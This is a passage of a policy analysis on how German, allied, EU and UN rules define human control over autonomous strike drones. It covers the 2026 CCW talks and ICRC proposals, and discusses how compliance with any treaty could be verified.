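The AfD asked how Germany would keep American or British technical standards from undermining its rejection of fully autonomous attacks. The government answered that NATO's principles keep law, ethics and technology in harmony throughout a system's life. The principles may be too broad to ensure this. The Cove quotes NATO's standard as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which an army could satisfy either by confirming each target or by planning a search carefully before launch. Germany also intends to use a NATO toolkit for assessing AI systems if NATO's current tests of it succeed.

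Allies most often use US Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, for comparison. It requires the Pentagon's autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. Because the requirement applies to the design, a buyer can at least ask an engineer how the drone meets it.

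The American policy context has changed since then. In the preamble to their questions, the AfD members cite a Pentagon AI strategy of 9 January 2026 that replaces what it calls utopian idealism with realism. Given this view, the Pentagon may consider less human judgement "appropriate" under the directive's existing wording.

### The European Union regulates around the weapon

Of the European and NATO texts, the EU's AI Act has the strongest enforcement provisions, including supervisory authorities and penalties, but it doesn't apply to strike drones. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a company.

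In a legal opinion of January 2025, attached to its policy, the German defence ministry (BMVg) warns that the exemption depends on an AI system's purpose, and that a system isn't exempt just because the ministry uses it. There is no case law on this yet, and the EU's Court of Justice tends to read such exceptions narrowly. Software that ranks applicants for an office job in the ministry could therefore face stricter legal duties than software that picks a truck as a target. The ministry argues for using the exemption where it can, because disclosure may reveal secrets and paperwork can delay the rapid build-up of the forces.

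The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, bars support for lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over selection and attack in strikes against humans. The bar applies to projects that seek the Fund's money, and the European Commission can refuse to pay. But the regulation requires only that human control be possible, so a maker could offer one mode in which an operator confirms each target and another in which nobody does. Because the bar refers to strikes against humans, a maker could also argue that it does not cover a drone that attacks vehicles such as tanks.

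The bar doesn't apply to what Germany buys from Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall with its own budget. It also doesn't automatically apply to the EU's newer defence programmes, each of which has its own eligibility rules. Security.Table reports that Romania is ordering Quantum Systems' Vector under SAFE, an EU loan scheme for arms purchases. The Vector is a reconnaissance drone, so the bar wouldn't affect that order in any case. If a country borrowed for strike drones, whether a similar restriction applied would depend on the SAFE regulation itself.

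### One drone, two ways of attacking

Suppose an army has a drone with both modes from the farm-lorry case. In one mode, the drone attacks by itself once an operator has confirmed a truck. In the other, it attacks any army truck in an area approved before launch. The results for the official formulas are interpretations of their wording, since no government has published such a test.

| Wording | Who uses it | Operator confirms the truck | Only the target type is approved |
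|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Makers and many politicians | Passes | Fails |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Germany, France | Passes | Can pass, with limits on target, area and time |
| Appropriate human oversight | Britain | Probably passes | Depends on the context |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Passes | Can pass |
| Appropriate levels of judgment and care | NATO | Passes | Can pass |
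| Possibility of meaningful human control in strikes against humans | European Defence Fund | Passes | Passes if the drone also has the other mode |
| Ability to intervene during the attack | Bundestag's researchers | Doubtful once the link fails | Mostly fails without a link |

Only "human in the loop" clearly separates the two modes, and none of the governments' formulas includes it. It is still an imperfect standard, because an operator who confirms a blurred picture in two seconds is in the loop, while a commander who has closed a road, counted the traffic and limited the search to ten minutes is not. "Judgement" describes the commander's work better, but he can exercise it long before the strike, and it is harder to prove afterwards that he did.

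"Control" is the term furthest from its everyday meaning. Most people would assume that somebody can stop a weapon that is under human control. Under the German policy, the term can also cover a weapon that nobody can reach, provided that people trained for it, tested it and set its limits. The ministry could therefore truthfully tell a member of parliament that its drones remain under human control even if nobody could stop them.

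### Who could enforce them

Nearly all of these texts rely on the ministry that wrote them to check compliance. In Germany, a new AI system needs a conformity check and a permit before use, and another conformity check after any substantial change. A retrained model must be validated again. Qualified staff who didn't work directly on the system carry out the validation, but the policy doesn't require them to be independent of the ministry. On paper, these rules address much of the concern about software updates, though under the same policy weapons software should change fairly often and may even be updated during a mission.

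A council of the ministry's AI officers sets guidelines and coordinates. It doesn't take over existing responsibilities, so it probably couldn't stop a purchase. The ministry wants contracts to include at least its measures against biased data as a binding minimum, with independent checks. The ministry's section on human control contains no such instruction.

Britain relies on a similar arrangement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) describe senior officers who are accountable for AI ethics and advised by a panel. The Army and the agency that buys submarines were among the first to apply the ministry's AI directive, JSP 936. Outsiders could read its principles, but the second part, a toolkit that project teams use to assess ethical risks and apply those principles, was not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a training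 tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory.

The Pentagon likewise enforces its own directive, and NATO has no court in which one ally could sue another over the principles. The Commission can penalise firms by withholding Defence Fund money, but only if they applied for it.

Parliaments have more power than any of these bodies if they choose to use it. The Bundestag must approve each armed deployment, and the government says this is how members influence the rules of engagement. But a mandate sets a general framework, and members are unlikely to debate what a drone does when its link fails. The budget committee could attach conditions on human control to the next orders, as it did on cost and technical maturity. Regardless of its own policy, a ministry must also follow the law of armed conflict and, if its state is party to Additional Protocol I, carry out the weapons review.

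### Why governments want room, and what critics answer

The German ministry gives several reasons for not fixing the human's role in advance. It expects to face enemies who leave decisions to machines, which makes combat faster and deadlier. It weighs the risk of not using AI as well as the risk of using it, because the Bundeswehr is short of people, and people are sometimes slower and more error-prone than AI. It also says situations differ, and a ship defending itself against a salvo of missiles is a clear example. Presse Augsburg's *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* reports that Frank Sauer, who researches the subject at a Bundeswehr university, calls the policy almost a textbook example because it does justice to that complexity.

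Jutta Weber, a technology researcher at Paderborn University, replies in the same article that the policy leaves completely open when a human has to decide in the process of finding and attacking a target. Ralf Stegner, the Social Democrat who chairs the Bundestag's subcommittee on arms control, sees an effort but not yet a "gold standard". Marxsen (2026) likewise finds in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that relevant human control needs a more precise definition, and wants Germany to work hard for international rules. According to Eckert, the government has instead pushed abroad for more leeway.

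Nicole Gohlke of the Left party told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that anyone who orders large numbers of drones able to attack without a radio link knowingly accepts breaches of international law. That claim is too strong, because an army can own such drones and forbid their use near civilians. She also demanded that Pistorius disclose whether the three German models allow effective human control until impact, which he could do without revealing much to Russia.

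Weber's criticism is harder to answer because the ministry's examples are the easy cases, with air combat and the open sea on one side and cities on the other. The first German strike drones are going to a tank brigade in Lithuania, where the likely targets are vehicles on roads between farms and villages. The policy gives a commander there almost no guidance on whether a person has to look at a vehicle before a drone strikes it. The ministry also wants ethical assessments to consider how norms shift in crisis and conflict, so the level of human involvement that seems appropriate in peacetime could fall soon after a war begins.

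The ministry could keep its policy flexible at sea while requiring confirmation by default for attacks on ground vehicles. The policy would list the exceptions and the rank that must approve each one. The ministry itself has reportedly described this arrangement, in which an operator authorises the strike once the drone has found a target. Writing it into the policy would have little downside except under jamming, when some drones would return or crash without attacking.

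## United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

A German rule that an operator must confirm every attack on a ground vehicle would apply only to the Bundeswehr. Governments have been discussing common rules in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 they agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a set of possible rules for them, but in November they could not agree to start negotiating a treaty.

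### A convention that works by consensus

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on specific weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols that bind only the states that join them. The convention has 128 parties. The Dutch government's statement *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that these include all the major military powers, unlike the parties to some other weapons treaties.

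The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that a hundred others support. It can also use procedure to slow the talks. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the meetings, describes states refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, keeping observers out and insisting on informal sessions.

Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, found that requiring consensus works poorly as a way to encourage compromise on autonomous weapons. In theory, states compromise because none of them gets anything without an agreement. But several great powers consistently oppose new rules, and weaker states form coalitions to gain influence. Together, these tendencies hinder the usual exchange of concessions. A likely reason is that a government satisfied with existing law loses nothing if the talks fail.

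Experts held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a group of governmental experts, in which national delegations hold the discussions. In 2023 they asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group was to leave open whether that instrument would be legally binding. It had 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

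### What the experts adopted on 4 September 2026

The group adopted its final report on 4 September, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Consensus means that no party objected, but several were unhappy with the text.

The description of an autonomous weapon, in paragraph 25, remained open until the last day. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* says it was so difficult because "autonomous weapon" covers any system with certain capabilities, rather than a particular kind of object such as a landmine. A draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described weapons combined with other technology into one system that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. The group later changed the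 wording.

Before the adoption, In den Bosch read out how the group understood the new version. The United Nations published his remarks in a machine transcript, which is not an official record. He said the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria but adopted none.

He also explained which targets count as chosen by people. If the personnel planning or carrying out an attack have chosen a group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified, the system isn't selecting the targets in the relevant sense. If they only name a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the system falls under the description.

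The UN description is far wider than Germany's own definition. It could easily cover a drone built to hunt tanks, which the German definition excludes. Germany did not block the UN text, but In den Bosch called the description a "working characterization", and it leaves states free to adopt a different understanding later.

The rules follow a two-tier approach. According to SIPRI, the first tier prohibits weapons that armies can't use without breaking the law of armed conflict, and the second sets limits and requirements for all the others. Before the final session, states still disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier. The adopted report includes restrictions on systems that can't comply with the law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Since using such systems is already unlawful, these restrictions mostly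 restate existing obligations.

A week later, In den Bosch summarised the requirements for the remaining weapons at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Armies need human judgement and control to ensure they comply with the law, and the elements specify how people exercise them. States should reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and the requirements also include measures on responsibility and accountability. People must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

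The phrase "be able to" is a deliberate weakening of the requirement. In den Bosch had told delegations the day before the adoption that ensuring understanding is difficult, so the text requires only that understanding is possible. An army could meet this requirement by providing a clear manual, even if its drone crews had never read it.

### Compromises on human control

*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a post from the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point, reports that several states wanted more at the March session and pressed for binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life.

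The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, shows how the draft became weaker. In den Bosch removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations had rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. In den Bosch said the paragraph might return in future negotiations. Armenia regretted that the draft did not mention transfers of such weapons or the risk of their falling into the wrong hands. Both omissions concern makers and exporters more than the armies that use the weapons.

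Switzerland called that draft the minimum and warned against diluting it further, but further changes followed. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

Turkey, whose manufacturer STM makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus with reservations. It reads "must" as referring only to obligations that each state already has. It also says that references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey reads the elements as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised in advance, giving self-protection and navigation as examples. If this reading also covers targeting, an officer could meet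 the requirement by approving a search for army trucks in a marked area, without anyone confirming that the target found is a truck.

Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide its forms and methods. The parties were therefore able to agree that "control" is necessary partly because they mean different things by the word, which already has different meanings in German, British and American policy.

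### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. It was backed by 163 states, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted 156 states in support of a more cautious resolution a year earlier. That resolution asked the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

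The General Assembly decides by majority, and its resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states are outside it and had no say in the decision that followed in Geneva.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. The campaigners wanted it to give the experts one year to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria had argued in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Support for negotiations had been growing. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour after the September session, including 70 CCW parties. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties in August. At the conference, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty, according to the campaign.

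LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet that relays reports by the Guardian and the Associated Press, writes that Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks, and that the United States did not support legally binding rules. Both governments have praised the CCW as the right place to discuss the subject, and either can block a decision there. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. In an earlier submission, the United States called the expert group the best opportunity for progress.

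The EU's position is closer to the campaigners' than to Russia's. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, the EU has endorsed the two-tier approach in its statements to the experts and insisted that people must be able to make the decisions on lethal force, control the weapons they use and answer for the results. Germany supports banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating the rest internationally, but it defines "fully autonomous" so narrowly that the ban would cover little.

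Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua. The country uses drones such as the Hornet in large numbers and is testing others that pick their own targets. A two-tier protocol could still allow such drones to attack tanks as long as commanders set suitable limits, so it might restrict Ukraine less than expected.

The parties agreed on a mandate for 2027 and 2028. The experts will develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 they are to recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

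Both assessments are reasonable. The group must now elaborate the instrument itself, whereas the old mandate required only elements of one. But a binding protocol will need consensus in 2028, as it did in 2026, and nothing in the mandate makes Russia or the United States more likely to agree. The campaigners also complained that states had shut civil society out of many discussions, which makes it harder to establish who blocked what.

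If the convention stays blocked, states could negotiate elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, Anews reports. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, but Russia, China and the United States never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could probably set stricter rules but bind fewer of the most important armies.

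### The bans that the Red Cross and campaigners propose

The ICRC considered the draft report for the experts' final session a sufficient basis for negotiations, but wanted to add to it. The ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target humans directly. In its working paper, the ICRC (2026) says the ban on targeting humans should cover both weapons designed for that purpose and weapons used for it. A crew would therefore break the rule by setting a drone sold for attacking vehicles to look for soldiers.

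All other autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks or warships. A drone could search for tanks but not for pickups, even if soldiers often drive them. An operator could still identify and attack a particular pickup or soldier, because the restrictions apply only when the weapon selects the target.

Stop Killer Robots similarly demands a ban on weapons that target people and on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. States would need to define "meaningfully", which they have avoided doing for years. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature is easier to write into a drone's settings, because a ministry can list the permitted target types. It would still permit an attack on a tank whose crew is trying to surrender, unless other rules required someone to be able to stop the attack.

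These proposals would affect the drones in this market differently. Germany is buying the HX-2 and the Virtus mainly to attack military vehicles, and the proposals would allow a drone to search for tanks if it was predictable enough. The "Terminator mode" that a Ukrainian manufacturer described, in which drones are told to destroy everything they meet, would break the ban on targeting people. The propane tanks that Russia's Molniya apparently looked for in Zaporizhzhia are not military by nature, and attacking a civilian petrol station was already illegal.

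### Does existing law need a treaty?

Russia argued against new rules at the preparatory meeting in September. It said that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that there is no convincing reason for further restrictions or bans. It added that autonomous weapons can offer considerable advantages for complying with the law of armed conflict.

Almost everyone accepts that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but the ICRC and some military lawyers interpret the same treaties differently on what is required when no person has seen the target. Austria fears that without common rules, countries will adopt many different interpretations, and the policies of Germany, Britain and the United States give that fear some support. A treaty could settle the question by limiting the types of target or by requiring that an abort link be maintained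 except in listed circumstances.

A treaty could also leave the question unsettled. If the drafters have to give up every precise term to get Russia's agreement, the result will be another formula like "appropriate human judgement", which an army can interpret as it likes. A treaty adds most where it contains a rule that existing law lacks, and the clearest example is the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A treaty that only repeated the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians would change little, though it might make it harder for governments to go back on what they accepted in September.

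The argument that autonomous weapons could save civilians is weaker against restrictions than against a complete ban. If a drone tells tanks from lorries better than a tired gunner, a two-tier treaty would let armies use it against tanks. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) makes a similar point about the wider debate, arguing that treating every outcome short of a ban as a failure can hide how much governments agree on.

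A more serious objection is that a treaty would restrain the armies that obey it but not Russia's. Under heavy jamming, a European brigade might have to let its drones return without attacking while Russian drones kept searching for targets. Ukraine's reported willingness to accept a protocol counts against this objection, since no other country has more to lose from an unequal rule. But a country risks little by supporting a protocol it expects Russia to block, so Ukraine's position would be better evidence if the talks came close to succeeding.

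Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International wants states to act before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice", Human Rights Watch reported in November. Armies find it hard to give up weapons they have bought, trained with and planned around. By the time the experts make their recommendation in 2028, Germany should have strike-drone units in service and manufacturers with large factories that need orders. Early rules, however, risk being tied to today's technology, which is one reason In den Bosch sought a description that would remain useful for years.

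### Does a confirmed attack fall under the description?

If an HX-2's operator confirms a tank before the drone attacks, the attack does not make the drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The answer is less obvious under the September description.

But paragraph 25 depends on what the system can do, and the same drone may also be able to search for a tank that nobody has confirmed. In den Bosch said that any system with this capability is included when it is used. Read literally, the description then covers the drone even when its crew confirms every target. It would not matter that Helsing sells the drone as a weapon with a human in or on the loop, because the purpose of the design does not count.

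The table applies his explanation to several designs. These are interpretations, since no UN body has ruled on any of them.

| What the drone is able to do | Under the September description? |
|---|---|
| Attack only a vehicle that an operator has confirmed, and otherwise turn back | Probably not |
| Find the confirmed vehicle again after losing sight of it | Probably not, though it may pick the wrong one |
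| Attack the vehicles of one column that a reconnaissance crew has identified | Probably not |
| Attack any army truck in an approved area | Yes |
| Wait for confirmation or search by itself, depending on a setting | Probably yes, in either setting |

If a drone's lost-link behaviour is fixed in its design, that behaviour helps determine whether the drone can select its own target. A drone that always turns back if it receives no confirmation cannot, but one that continues searching can. If the crew can choose either behaviour from a menu, the drone has the capability whichever they choose. Their choice then mainly affects how well people control the attack and whether it is lawful.

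The meaning of "capable" is also unclear. Ukraine reportedly wanted its HX-2s with target recognition switched off. If the function is still in the software, the drone is probably still capable of using it. If Helsing has removed the function but could restore it in an update, whether the drone counts as capable is debatable. A definition that counted every possible update would cover almost any drone with a camera and a decent computer, which states are unlikely to accept. But one that ignored updates would let a maker deliver a drone without the function and add it a week later.

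It remains a borderline case when an HX-2 loses its link while flying to a single reported tank that no one has yet confirmed. Personnel have determined the target, but if the report contains only coordinates and the words "main battle tank", the software has little information beyond the target's location and vehicle class.

*Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) compares the American definition with the UN chair's, both of which depend on the word "select". An older working paper, CCW GGE (2019), focuses instead on use, arguing that the legal requirements could depend on how the commander or operator employs a weapon's autonomous functions. The two approaches are compatible, because a weapon can need safeguards for what it is capable of, while the lawfulness of a particular attack can depend on how the weapon was used. Including the HX-2 in the description would not ban it, and a crew that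 confirmed each tank from a clear image should have little trouble showing that it had exercised human judgement.

### Inspecting software

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a gun barrel, but a drone that waits for a person to confirm a strike may look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be one line in a settings file. Finding a Jetson computer on board would not show which kind it is, since drones also use such computers to navigate.

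The inspector would learn more from reading the software, but governments and makers guard it closely. Turkey stated for the record in September that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Russia is very unlikely to let foreigners read the V2U's software, and Germany has good reason to keep the HX-2's software from Russia, because an enemy that knew its weaknesses could fool it more easily.

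Inspectors could make a more limited check using a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a program and changes if anyone alters a single character of it. Trusted reviewers would examine one version of the program and record its hash. Inspectors could later confirm that the drones in a depot carried the same version without reading the program themselves. The settings and the recognition model would need hashes too, because lowering a threshold or adding a target type can change what the drone attacks. The check would cover only the drones presented, and an army could load another version after the inspection.

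Inspectors could instead watch a test in which someone cuts the link before the operator has confirmed a target. If the drone attacks, it can clearly do so without confirmation. If it turns back, the inspectors have learned only how it behaves with that software and those settings. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and behaved differently on the road, and a state that wanted to cheat could do the same with a drone.

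A ban on targeting people would be particularly hard to check this way. Software needs to recognise people to hold fire when a child is standing near a tank. The same model can supply the coordinates for an attack, so finding a "person" class in the program would not show whether the drone targets people. Inspectors would have to establish what the drone does after it recognises someone. A treaty that discouraged makers from including the class could make the drones more dangerous to civilians.

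The September description is based on capability, so verifying which weapons it covers would be somewhat easier than verifying how an army used them. A state could declare all drones that have a search function, and a single recorded attack without a link to an operator or an operator's confirmation would show that a declaration was false. Investigators would still depend on the attacking army's records to establish whether people exercised enough judgement in a particular strike.

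Defenders of a treaty can reply that states accept many rules without inspections. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and no army is known to have fielded such lasers on any scale since. But armies had other ways to achieve what those lasers would have done, while a drone that can search without a link to its operator meets a pressing need for an army whose signals are jammed. States would therefore be more tempted to cheat, and more likely to suspect each other of cheating.

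Compliance with a purchase contract is easier to verify than compliance with a treaty, because the buyer can demand access that a foreign government would refuse. SIPRI held a briefing on this during the experts' March session. The programme, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as the stage when requirements for people and machines take shape and legal reviews happen. Germany could require Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall to provide the hash of each approved software version, record every change of mode and let German inspectors run the test with the cut link. It could then publish results that would not help an enemy, such as whether a drone attacks without confirmation. Other governments would still have to trust Germany that the drones in its depots run the version it tested.
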